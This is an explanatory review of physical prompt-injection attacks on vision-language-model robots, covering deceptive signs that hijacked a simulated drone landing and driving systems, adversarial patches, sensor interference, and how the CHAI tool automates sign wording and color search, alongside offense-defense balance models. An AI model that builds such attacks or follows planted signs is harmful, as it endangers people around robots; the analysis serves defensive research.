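# Do attackers or defenders gain when physical attacks on robots can be optimized cheaply?

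## Robots that see and read, and how their surroundings can be used against them

A drone in difficulty has to land on one of two neighboring rooftops, one clear and the other strewn with debris. It photographs both, passes the picture to an AI model that can answer questions about images, and flies to the roof the model names. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this landing in a flight simulator, and the drone chose the clear roof every time. When a sign with a few words calling it safe was added to the debris-covered roof, the drone went there in 92% of runs of the same flight. In the example printed in the paper, the model wrote that the other roof looked empty, but it preferred the one with the sign because of the explicit indication of safety.

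The attack left the drone's software untouched. A program, rather than a person, chose the wording by proposing signs, trying them on the model and keeping what worked. If such a search costs little to run, anyone who has a printer and wants to cause harm can use it. But the drone's manufacturer can run the same search before the drone flies and fix the weaknesses it finds. It is not obvious whether the attacker or the manufacturer gains more.

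The drone is an *embodied agent*, an AI system that senses the physical world and moves a machine in it. Delivery robots, driverless cars and robot arms are also embodied agents. The model that picked the roof is a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. Engineers want VLMs in robots because the models cope with situations nobody programmed for. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers behind the rooftop experiment, expects VLMs to play a major role in future robots, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

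### Three ways to build the machine

How much a sign can do depends on what happens between the camera and the motors.

The older design splits the work among separate programs. One finds objects in the camera image and gives each a label from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, stop sign or cup. Another uses the labels and positions to plan a route or a grasp, and a controller carries out the plan. Some robots that use a language model for planning still perceive their surroundings this way. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes robot arms whose language model receives information about the scene only through a conventional object detector. An outsider can try to make the labels wrong but cannot give the robot an order by writing it on a wall, because the sentence matches nothing on the list (unless an engineer has added a component that reads text).

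In the second design, a VLM processes images of the scene and outputs a decision in words, which a conventional controller executes. The rooftop drone works this way, as does DriveLM, a research driving system that queries a VLM several times about six camera views before choosing an action such as braking. The design has a safety advantage because a second program can check the written decision before anything moves. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of 58 attack studies and 61 defense studies, and add that the advantage disappears if the controller accepts the plan by default. The design also gives outsiders more ways to attack. Any legible text in view can influence the decision, and where the VLM is a commercial product, an attacker can often rent access to the same model and practice on it.

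A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) does away with the sentence in the middle. It turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, describe the usual construction: encoders convert the images and the instruction into numbers, a language model converts these into "action tokens", and a decoder converts the tokens into motion. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, write the whole thing as

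a_t = VLA(o_t, l)

where o_t is what the sensors observe at time t, l is the instruction and a_t is the next action. A VLA may produce no readable plan at all, so the owner loses the natural place for a check. Errors also feed on themselves. A wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the next movement starts from that wrong view. For the outsider there is a different opening. Developers make the open VLAs by further training of open VLMs, and anyone can download the parent model and study it.

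A real robot can combine these designs, with one model planning the steps of a task and a VLA performing each step. Such a robot has the weaknesses of both designs.

### Routes of attack

A *deceptive sign* is readable text placed in a scene so that a model treats it as an instruction or as evidence. The model reads the words correctly but gives them authority they shouldn't have. Liu and colleagues stress that a filter for malicious language would not solve this, since a harmless sentence can still wrongly override the operator's order. Robots can't ignore all text either, because some of it matters to their task. A driverless car, for example, has to obey a road worker holding up a sign.

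An *adversarial patch* is a printed picture that changes a model's output through its pattern rather than through readable text. To a passer-by it may look like abstract art. Someone with access to the model makes the patch by adjusting its colors a little at a time to raise the average probability of a wrong answer across many backgrounds, positions, sizes and angles. This averaging lets one patch work in scenes its maker has never seen.

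The third kind of physical attack interferes with the sensors themselves. Lu and colleagues tested six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones. A laser can saturate a camera's light sensor, and a projector can throw a false image into the scene. Electromagnetic interference (unwanted radio energy) can corrupt the picture on its way from the camera to the computer. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor in an image stabilizer, so that the stabilizer compensates for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. Ultrasound or a modulated laser can also inject a voice command into a microphone without anyone in the room hearing it.

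Liu and colleagues group patches with sensor interference, because both corrupt the raw observation, and put signs in a separate class. That grouping helps a defender decide what to fix, since signs require rules about who may give orders, while patches and interference require sturdier perception. For comparing the resources each attack takes, it is more useful to group signs with patches, because both are printed objects that keep working after the person who put them up has left. Interference requires equipment on site, though the attacker can switch it off and leave nothing behind.

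All three differ from breaking into the robot's software. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, point to known flaws in the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. An intruder on the network can register a false component, impersonate a real one or forge messages. Authentication and encryption prevent many of these attacks, but they don't stop an attack that uses a poster.

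### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the full system, including its architecture and training data, and can calculate how each change to an input would change the output. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In a *gray-box attack*, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use.

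An attack is called "black-box" when the attacker cannot see inside the model, even if they know a lot about the robot's task. In the rooftop study, the black-box attacker knew the drone's task and the standing instructions its operator had given the VLM. Burbano and colleagues argue that such information often appears in product documentation or leaks, which is plausible for mass-market products but less so for a private fleet.

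A *query* is one input submitted to the target model, or to a copy of it, to see how it responds. Some models return a confidence score with each answer, so the attacker can see whether a failed attempt improved on earlier ones. Attackers get less information from models that return only the answer.

The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. It means little without the rate at which the same effect occurs with no attack. In one of Burbano and colleagues' driving tests, the open VLM InternVL gave the attacker's chosen answer 51% of the time with a sign in view and 33% of the time without one. The sign therefore accounted for 18 percentage points, and the other 33 came from the model driving badly even without an attack.

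Studies also define success differently, so their success rates should not be ranked together. Samarakoon and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the robot's plan matches what the note was meant to bring about. Lu and colleagues record whether the robot completed its task. Huang and colleagues object that a stalled robot has failed without endangering anybody, so they count breaches of limits on distance, speed and contact, which they derive from an international standard for robots working near people. On that stricter measure, their attacks on VLAs succeeded in 50% to 67% of cases, depending on the category of danger.

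An attack *transfers* if it works on scenes, models or languages other than those it was optimized on. A sign that works only on one photograph of one roof is of little use to an attacker, who needs it to work from whatever angle the drone approaches. Ideally, it would also work on drones from other manufacturers.

### From stickers to sentences

Printed attacks are older than robots that read. Researchers had already fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames when Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti. The classifier they targeted misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a round sticker that made a classifier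 report a toaster with 99% confidence when it had previously identified a banana correctly. Both attacks were mainly white-box, and Eykholt and colleagues had built their road-sign classifiers themselves. Brown and colleagues did train a patch on four models and try it on a fifth, but the printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled much of the image. Both attacks also targeted classifiers, which only label a picture. Object detectors, which have to find a sign in a scene before naming it, were harder to fool. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this point in reply, though later attacks did fool detectors.

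Attacks using readable text arrived with models trained on pictures and captions together. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, traces them to work by Goh and colleagues on CLIP, an early model of this kind. Sticking a handwritten label on an object, with no calculation needed, was enough to make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label said. A later benchmark of 99 vision-language models found that misleading text cut their accuracy by 26% on average.

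Those attacks only made a model misidentify an object. When a VLM decides what a robot does next, text in view can change that decision. Samarakoon and colleagues photographed a table with colored baskets, fruit and vegetables, and laid one of 20 printed notes beside them. They then asked three VLMs to plan a sorting task for a robot arm. Over 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. No arm carried out the plans, and newer models may do better or worse. Still, the attacks reached these rates with notes that the researchers wrote by hand and did not optimize for a particular model. A plan hardly ever went wrong unless the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, but the models often mentioned the note and carried on with the original task. A low success rate can therefore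 mean that a model overlooks the text or that it reads it but does not follow it, and only the second should give a robot's owner much reassurance.

Attacks that use text thus don't require most of the expertise that the 2017 attacks did. The attacker no longer needs the model's internals to make a reasonable first guess, and because many models read the same languages, there is some reason to expect an effective sign to work on several of them.

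Patches still work against some robots, though, and whether they work better than words seems to depend on the robot's design. Against a VLM choosing between rooftops, Burbano and colleagues found that a white-box patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded only 10% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they tested LLaRA, an open VLA, on 14 simulated tasks. Adding plain words to the image changed its failure rate by at most 20 percentage points, up or down, while white-box patches raised it by 45 to 97 points. Patches made without full access to LLaRA added fewer than 20 points on any task. These are single experiments on models that are now old, and nobody had optimized the words used on LLaRA. Still, they suggest that low-effort, black-box attacks are mostly a problem for robots that make decisions in language.

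### Three costs

Whether attackers or defenders gain from automated search depends on how much each side must spend compared with the other. Scholars of conflict call this comparison the *offense-defense balance*.

An attacker must first find an attack that works. The cost of this search depends on the number of queries, the price of each query and whether the attacker can reach the target model or a good enough copy. The defender can run the same search, but doesn't always have better access to the model. Most leading VLMs are available only through restricted interfaces, which, as Burbano and colleagues note, hide the model's internals from defenders as well as attackers. A robot maker has the internals only if it built the model or chose an open one, and attackers can download an open model too.

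Each *placement*, meaning one physical use of the attack such as putting up one sign in one location, takes materials, a trip and some risk of being caught. The sign also has to work in rain, in glare and from odd angles. If the attack transfers well to new locations and models, the attacker can use one search for many placements; otherwise, each new location or model may require another search.

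The last cost is repair, which only the defender bears. The defender has to notice the attack, find a remedy, check that the robot can still read the signs it should, and install the remedy on every machine in use. Until then the same sign keeps working, unless the operator grounds the machines or limits where they may go, which also costs money. A manufacturer avoids most of this expense if it finds the weakness before selling the machines. If it learns of the weakness from an accident, it pays the full amount, and the attacker can put up more signs until the remedy is installed.

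## What it means for attack or defense to have the advantage

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis set it out in 1978, in an article on why states that prefer peace can still end up arming against each other. Where attacking is easy compared with defending, every state has more to fear from its neighbors and more reason to strike before they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that Jervis described ease both in terms of how much an attacker's spending achieves against a defender's and in terms of how much a state gains by moving first. Most later scholars kept only the comparison of spending.

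In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage.

A ratio of 3:1 doesn't rule out an invasion, since a state with ten times its neighbor's budget can afford that and win. Similarly, a successful attack on a robot doesn't show that attackers have the advantage. The rooftop sign's 92% success rate doesn't measure what the search cost or what the drone's maker would have had to spend to make the sign useless. If a day of engineering would have stopped that sign and every similar one, defense has the advantage despite the 92% success rate. But a sign that works one time in twenty could still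 favor the attacker if each attempt takes only a sheet of paper and nobody can find a fix.

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* argues that any measure of the balance must include what an operation is worth to each side, as well as what it costs. The paper analyzes the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Someone who would enjoy seeing a delivery robot stall will spend much less on an attack than someone who wants to bring down a drone over a crowd. Slayton also finds that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure rather than information networks. This may not apply to robots that read signs, because a sign only has to come into view of a camera, whereas the makers of Stuxnet had to get their code into a guarded plant and used four separate unknown flaws in Windows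 to do it.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

A fixed ratio such as 3:1 assumes that the scale of spending doesn't matter. If $3 million just overcomes $1 million, then $6 million should just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a defensive wall to show why this can fail. A wall along half a border does little good, because the attacker goes around it. Doubling the budget completes the wall and much more than doubles its effect. So the balance can shift just because both sides invest more. For robots, cheap automated search has a similar effect to larger budgets, because each dollar buys both attackers and defenders more searching.

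To study such shifts, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a *contest success function*, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the expected degree of success. For a given D and a chosen level of success, the balance is D divided by the smallest A at which E[S] reaches that level. This inverts Glaser and Kaufmann's fraction, so a larger number means an easier attack.

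They apply the function to flaws in software. Suppose a system contains N flaws, both sides search for them, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can therefore use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which security engineers call *zero days*. The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all flaws. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to have

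E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. (Neither A nor D counts beyond N, since there is nothing more to find.) With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker spends the same | Attacker's effort needed for one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

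When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. At first, more searching gives the attacker more usable flaws. Past the midpoint, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds, and eventually no usable flaws are left. The defender is worst off at five units, where the attacker needs only two units to get a usable flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

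Assuming independent searches probably understates the defender's strength when both sides use the same software. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that overlap between the searches favors defense. If both searches find the same flaws in the same order, the attacker has A − D usable flaws, which is zero at equal spending. A robot maker and an attacker who run the same program on the same VLM might come fairly close to this, although searches that start from random guesses may not overlap much. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest and that searching doesn't get harder as flaws become scarce. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine each simplification and conclude that reasonable adjustments don't change the basic pattern.

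The pattern also appears outside software, wherever four conditions hold: fully defending any one point stops an attack there, enough money buys full defense at every point, the attacker can find gaps at lower levels of spending, and the overall result depends on what happens at the individual points. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors packed into a solid wall around a warship would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its missile nine times in ten, an average of one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. The attacker gains in this case however far both sides scale up.

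### Can a learned model run out of flaws?

A robot maker would rather be in the position of the software defender than that of the warship. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter essay for a general audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) say that the defender eventually discovers every flaw. This is optimistic even for ordinary software. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept that a system that never changes has finitely many flaws, but add that real systems rarely stay the same. Companies add functions, suppliers change the underlying code, and repairs sometimes introduce new flaws.

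A VLM's trust in a sign on a roof comes from training rather than from a particular line of code, and a great many inputs can trigger it. A list of a thousand common words yields 10^15 five-word signs. That number is finite, so the assumption holds in the narrowest sense. Nearly all of these signs are gibberish and presumably do nothing, but if only one in a billion misleads the robot, a million signs work, even before counting longer signs, other languages or printed patterns. A defender who blocks signs one by one will never get near the midpoint of the table, and before that point, more searching by both sides helps the attacker.

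Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when testing and repair can finish the job. They assume that in each round, testing has at least some probability ε of finding any given attack that still works, that the defender repairs whatever testing finds, and that no repair later comes undone. If there are N possible attacks, the probability that any of them still works after t rounds is at most

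N × (1 − ε)^t

which shrinks toward zero. A finite set does run out under these conditions. The trouble is that ε can be tiny. If each round tests one attack picked at random, ε is 1/N, so a larger set means both more attacks to close and a smaller chance of meeting each one.

Majumdar and Chavan then let the set of attacks grow, as it does when a model starts to accept longer inputs. The defender still repairs each attack eventually, but at every moment some other attack may remain open. For example, a defender who closes one attack a day from an endless list will eventually reach any given attack but will never close them all. This gives a robot's owner little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one attack that is still open.

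The defender does much better if one repair closes a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 working attacks and each round of testing hits one at random. If each repair closes only the attack that was hit, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds to close them all. Most of those rounds hit attacks the defender has already closed. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a family, the average is about 29 rounds.

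So the number of bad inputs matters less than how many of them each repair covers. For some deceptive signs, one repair could cover every version. If a drone used a depth sensor to judge whether a roof is clear, no wording in any language would help the attacker. A driverless car is harder to protect because it can't ignore all text. Majumdar and Chavan propose requiring each new version of a filter to block every attack in a growing collection and let through every input in a collection of harmless ones, so that a filter that blocks everything fails. For adversarial patches, it is difficult even to define the family that a repair should cover, because a patch has no meaning that a rule could refer to.

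Repairs to learned models can also be partial. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken earlier protections, and that when a model's answers vary from run to run, one successful retest proves little. Suppose a repair cuts a sign's success rate from 92% to 5%. The attacker can then put up twenty signs where one used to be enough. If every repair leaves some chance of success, the defender's position is closer to the warship's than to the software company's, because more signs get through when both sides spend more.

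The assumption behind Garfinkel and Dafoe's result therefore looks false for individual signs, for practical purposes. For families of signs, it may well be true for some robots, particularly those that can do their task without reading text. For other robots, whether it is true depends on how far retraining generalizes, which only experiments can settle.

### When the attacker adapts to the defense

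The attacker in the software model searches at random and pays no attention to what the defender has built. Real attackers study the defense. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks in which AI helps the attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's existing investment less effective, for instance by finding ways around a detector. The loss of effectiveness is the discount of the title. The probability of a breach is

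q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

where q₀ is the probability of a breach before either side invests in AI, d is the defender's investment, and s measures how much useful information the defender collects. The attacker's investment, a, enters through h, the strength of attacks, which rises with a, and through δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defense, which falls with a.

Bono then asks what one more unit does on each side. The ratio R is the increase in the probability of a breach from a little more attack, divided by the decrease from a little more defense. It works out as

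R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker invests. Below 1, an extra unit of defense achieves more than an extra unit of attack. The second term is what the attacker gains by wearing down the defense. It is zero if the defender has built nothing and grows in proportion to d, because there is more to wear down.

In a simple case, the defender's advantage disappears as it invests more. Suppose the attacker is just starting out, so h = 1, and δ and s are also 1. If the attacker's first units would raise h and lower δ at a rate of 0.5 each, then R = 0.5 + d. When the defender has invested nothing, an extra unit of defense does twice as much as an extra unit of attack. The two are equal at d = 0.5, and at d = 1 an extra unit of attack does one and a half times as much as one of defense.

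This is less bad for defenders than it sounds. If the probability of a breach started at 20%, the defender's investment has cut it to 11% at d = 1. Half of the rise in R in this example would have occurred even if the attacker never adapted, because defense has diminishing returns in this formula. Bono also measures investment in units of deployed AI, not in dollars, so a defender whose units are cheap enough can come out ahead on cost even with R above 1.

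Bono thinks defenders can reduce the discount by attacking their own systems first, but cannot remove it. Attackers adjust to a defense as soon as they meet it, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything else. Bono makes this argument only in prose, and simply assumes in the equations that δ falls as the attacker invests. The argument still seems reasonable for robots, because a maker that teaches its robots to distrust one style of sign gives attackers a reason to look for another. Attackers should adjust more slowly than on a computer network, though, because they must print the new sign and go and put it up.

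Bono's main result concerns defenders who have several systems to protect. If a defender has a fixed capacity to process information and protects each system separately, every system it adds leaves less capacity for the others, and the starting value of R grows in proportion to the number of systems. With ten systems, a starting ratio of 0.5 becomes 5. If what the defender learns from any one system helps fully with all the others, the ratio stays at 0.5, and if it helps half as much, the ratio is about 0.9. By analogy, a company whose delivery robots all benefit when one of them meets a deceptive sign is in a much better position than ten companies that don't share such incidents. Bono expects companies to share too little, since each bears the cost of sharing and gets only part of the benefit, but this argument comes from general economics, not from the model.

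### Making an attack not worth the effort

A defender can leave some flaws open if it can make searching for them unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan's second model treats this possibility as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees the plan before responding. The defender goes first and chooses the rate m at which it finds and closes a flaw before anyone exploits it, and the rate μ at which it repairs the flaw once an attack has begun. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching.

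Each unit of the attacker's effort costs c and adds r to its rate of discovery. A working attack earns the attacker v per unit of time until the defender repairs the flaw, which takes 1/μ on average, so finding the flaw first is worth v/μ. With effort a, the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). For a very small effort this is roughly ra/m, so the first bit of effort returns vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c. Further effort returns less. The attacker therefore doesn't bother at all if

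m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Fast discovery and fast repair can stand in for each other here, because only their product counts.

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with v = 4, r = 1 and c = 1, so the product mμ has to reach 4 to deter the attacker. A defender that starts with m = μ = 1 is under a successful attack half the time. If it loses 8 per unit of time while an attack is working, its expected loss is 4 per unit of time. If raising m by one costs 2 and raising μ by one costs 6, the cheapest way to deter the attacker costs about 5.9. That is more than the loss it would prevent, so the defender does best to spend nothing extra.

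At lower prices, the defender buys partial protection. If the two improvements cost 1.5 and 2, the best plan is to spend 1.4 and accept that a third of attacks will succeed, with a remaining expected loss of 1.6. Full deterrence would cost a further 2.0. These prices are illustrative, and nobody has measured the corresponding ones for robots. Still, the result suggests that a robot maker that tolerates some successful attacks is not necessarily careless. The result also depends on who bears the loss, because the defender in the model weighs only its own. Murphy and Stone observe that companies are rarely liable for the harm a breach does to others. If a delivery company had to pay for every injury its robots caused, deterrence would be worth buying at higher prices than it is now.

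In this model, automated search raises r, the attacker's rate of discovery, and so raises the level of defense needed to deter an attack. If the defender uses the same tools and m rises by the same factor, the two changes cancel, and the attacker has no more reason to attack than before. But m counts only flaws that the defender has both found and fixed, so the attacker gains if repairs don't keep up with search. For example, if a search program finds bad signs ten times faster but engineers still fix them at the old speed, m hardly rises.

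The limits of deterrence matter more for signs in the street than for attacks on computer networks. A defense deters only attackers who can see, or at least guess, how good it is, and someone who prints a sign because of a grudge may know nothing about a manufacturer's testing. That person may also get satisfaction from the attempt itself, in which case a short exposure window does little to deter them.

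### What shifts the balance, and defenders who don't defend

The answer depends on so many conditions that a general one may not be worth looking for, though some scholars give one. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, concludes that automation by AI helps cyber defense more than offense. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is skeptical of such verdicts. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, along with 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change each one. The resulting 44 expected effects point in different directions.

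Part of Lohn's objection is that people use the word "balance" for different things, among them the temptation to attack, the money each side spends, the damage done and the inconvenience that defense causes. Even the money is hard to estimate. Lohn mentions estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million. Lohn also objects that defenders want to shift the balance in their favor whichever side is ahead, so knowing what shifts it is more useful than knowing which side is ahead.

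This is good advice for somebody designing a defense. For robots, it means asking what happens when the price of a query falls, when a sign that fools one model also fools a second, or when an update takes a month instead of a day. The advice is less helpful to a city deciding whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements this year. The city needs an estimate, however rough, of how serious a threat a particular attacker currently poses to a particular kind of robot, and a list of influences doesn't provide one.

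Any such estimate also has to allow for owners who spend nothing on defense. Murphy and Stone argue that everyone writing on the balance assumes a defender who responds to threats, and that many companies hardly do. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, an attacker facing a defender with D = 0 keeps every flaw it finds. Each fall in the price of search then makes matters worse, with no midpoint after which they improve.

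Murphy and Stone think such companies have got by because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. They expect AI to end this by reducing the labor needed to attack firms that weren't previously worth the effort. This should apply only partly to physical attacks on robots, since software can take over the search but somebody still has to put up the sign. Unlike many of the companies Murphy and Stone describe, few robot owners could repair a VLM themselves, so their part is mostly to install the manufacturer's fix promptly.

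## How automated search finds a sign that misleads a robot

It is hard to work out what to print on a deceptive sign, because its colors can matter as well as its wording. Burbano and colleagues added signs to a photograph of pedestrians crossing in front of a car and submitted it to the research driving system DriveLM, running on the VLM GPT-4o. They tried two differently worded signs with instructions to proceed, and both times the model correctly output an instruction to stop. When they changed only the colors of one of the signs, the model output an instruction to drive.

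Nobody can predict which colors will make a sign mislead a robot, so a person would have to try one sign after another. CHAI (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI") is a program that automates these trials. Burbano and colleagues have released its code, so neither attackers nor manufacturers need to write their own.

### What the attacker starts with

The attacker in the study can place a poster or a screen in the camera's view but cannot touch the robot or alter the picture its camera sends. The attacker also has black-box access to the VLM, through offline queries or a limited remote connection, so the robot's owner does not see any of the failed attempts. If the VLM is a commercial product, though, its supplier might notice a customer submitting images of the same rooftops hundreds of times.

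The search also uses what the attacker knows about the robot's task and the VLM's standing instructions. In one experiment, a drone had to find a patrol car from a particular police department. The search produced a sign naming that department, which an attacker could put on any car. Burbano and colleagues did not test an attacker who has to guess the instructions, so it is unclear how much of CHAI's success depends on knowing them. Keeping the instructions secret would probably help defenders more with an unusual task than with an emergency landing, where anyone can guess that the drone is looking for somewhere safe.

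### One sign for many photographs

An attacker rarely knows exactly what the camera will see when the robot arrives. CHAI therefore looks for one sign that works on a whole set of photographs. Call the photographs I₁ to Iₙ, and let yᵢ be the answer the attacker wants for photograph i. A candidate sign π consists of a wording and an appearance, and g(Iᵢ, π) is the photograph with the sign pasted in. If f is the VLM and p its standing instructions, the search tries to maximize

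Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is just the number of photographs on which the sign succeeds. A sign that exploits a quirk of one photograph scores badly. Nothing in the formula penalizes a sign for looking odd, so the search may well settle on one that a passer-by would notice.

Without access to the model's internals, an attacker can only test signs and count how often each one works, and there are far too many to test them all. Burbano and colleagues note that English has roughly 170,000 words, which makes 29 billion possible two-word signs, not counting variations in color. CHAI handles this problem in two stages.

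In the first, a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) is given a description of the robot, its standing instructions, the attacker's goal and a length limit, and proposes a short phrase. The program pastes the phrase into the photographs in plain, high-contrast colors, submits them to the target VLM and records how often the attack succeeds. It then shows the language model the phrases tried so far with their scores and requests a new one. This adapts PAIR, an earlier method in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another stops refusing it. In the experiments, the list of phrases stopped at ten.

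### The cross-entropy method

The second stage picks the sign's colors and a phrase from the list. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, a general technique for problems where one can only try options and score them. The program divides the possible signs into regions and gives each region a probability. It draws a random batch of signs using these probabilities, scores them and keeps the best. Then it raises the probability of the regions that produced them and draws again.

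Here is one round with invented numbers. Suppose the list holds two phrases, A and B, and the colors are either muted or vivid. That makes four regions, each with a starting probability of 0.25. The program samples two signs from each region and tests each of the eight on ten photographs, which takes 80 queries. It keeps the best four signs.

| Region | Photographs on which its two signs succeeded | Signs kept | New probability |
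|---|---|---|---|
| A, muted | 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, vivid | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B, muted | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, vivid | 7 and 9 | 2 | 0.5 |

Each region's new probability is its share of the signs kept. Signs in the first batch succeeded on an average of 4.1 out of ten photographs. If each region's average stays the same, the next batch should average about 5.8. The search chooses words and colors together because an attacker who tested the phrases only in muted colors would have chosen phrase A and missed the best sign.

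Half of the second batch comes from B in vivid colors, so that region would supply many of the best signs even if it were no better than the others. In later rounds, the method corrects for this by dividing each kept sign's weight by the probability of its region. Suppose the next four signs kept are about equally good, and three are B in vivid colors and one is A in muted colors. Their regions get weights of 3/0.5 = 6 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.75 and 0.25.

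The method may not find the best possible sign. Once a region's probability falls to zero, the method never samples it again, although many versions prevent this by keeping a little probability everywhere. Burbano and colleagues also kept the search small to save queries. For the landing task, they searched only over the ten phrases and the six numbers that set the background and lettering colors, leaving out the text's size, font and position. They expect a longer search over more features would succeed more often.

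A white-box search on the open VLM InternVL2.5 8B did essentially no better than the black-box one. This is a small result, but it is discouraging for robot makers because it suggests that access to a model's internals may not help them find misleading signs faster than outsiders can.

### How often the signs worked

Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI against GPT-4o and InternVL on three tasks, with a little over a hundred images in all. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and one with people on it. In the tracking task, a conventional detector found the cars in a drone's camera image, and the VLM decided which was the police car. In the driving task, DriveLM chose an action based on photographs of real streets.

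The comparison method is adapted from *SceneTAP* (2024), in which a VLM looks at a single photograph and chooses misleading text and a place where it will blend in. It makes one attempt per photograph and does not use failed attempts to improve later ones. The table gives the attack success rate on the photographs used in the search.

| Model and task | No sign | *SceneTAP*'s method | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
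| GPT-4o, landing | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o, tracking | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o, driving | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% |
| InternVL, landing | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% |
| InternVL, tracking | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% |
| InternVL, driving | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% |

(The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz both give 95.5% as the highest rate for tracking, which doesn't match the paper's own results table.)

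How much searching helps varies a lot by task. When the drone was looking for a police car, a single informed guess misled GPT-4o 77% of the time, and searching added 15 percentage points. On the rooftops, guessing hardly worked, and searching added 66 points. However, the two methods worked under different constraints. Unlike CHAI, *SceneTAP* tries to make its text look natural, but it could fit the text to each photograph, while CHAI had to use one sign for all of them.

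InternVL's driving results are much weaker evidence than the others. The sign raised the rate by 25 points, from a base of 29%. For this task, the "correct" action was whatever the model had answered most often in eleven runs without a sign, so the 29% means InternVL often departed from its usual answer. CHAI's 7-point lead over the one-attempt method is also smaller than the spread of about 13 points that Burbano and colleagues report for each method.

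### Words and colors

Burbano and colleagues removed one part of the search at a time to measure what each contributes. With phrases from the list but only plain colors, the landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded 25.5% of the time. Optimizing the colors too raised this to 72.8%, a gain of 47 points. In the other five combinations of model and task, the gain was between 5 and 18 points.

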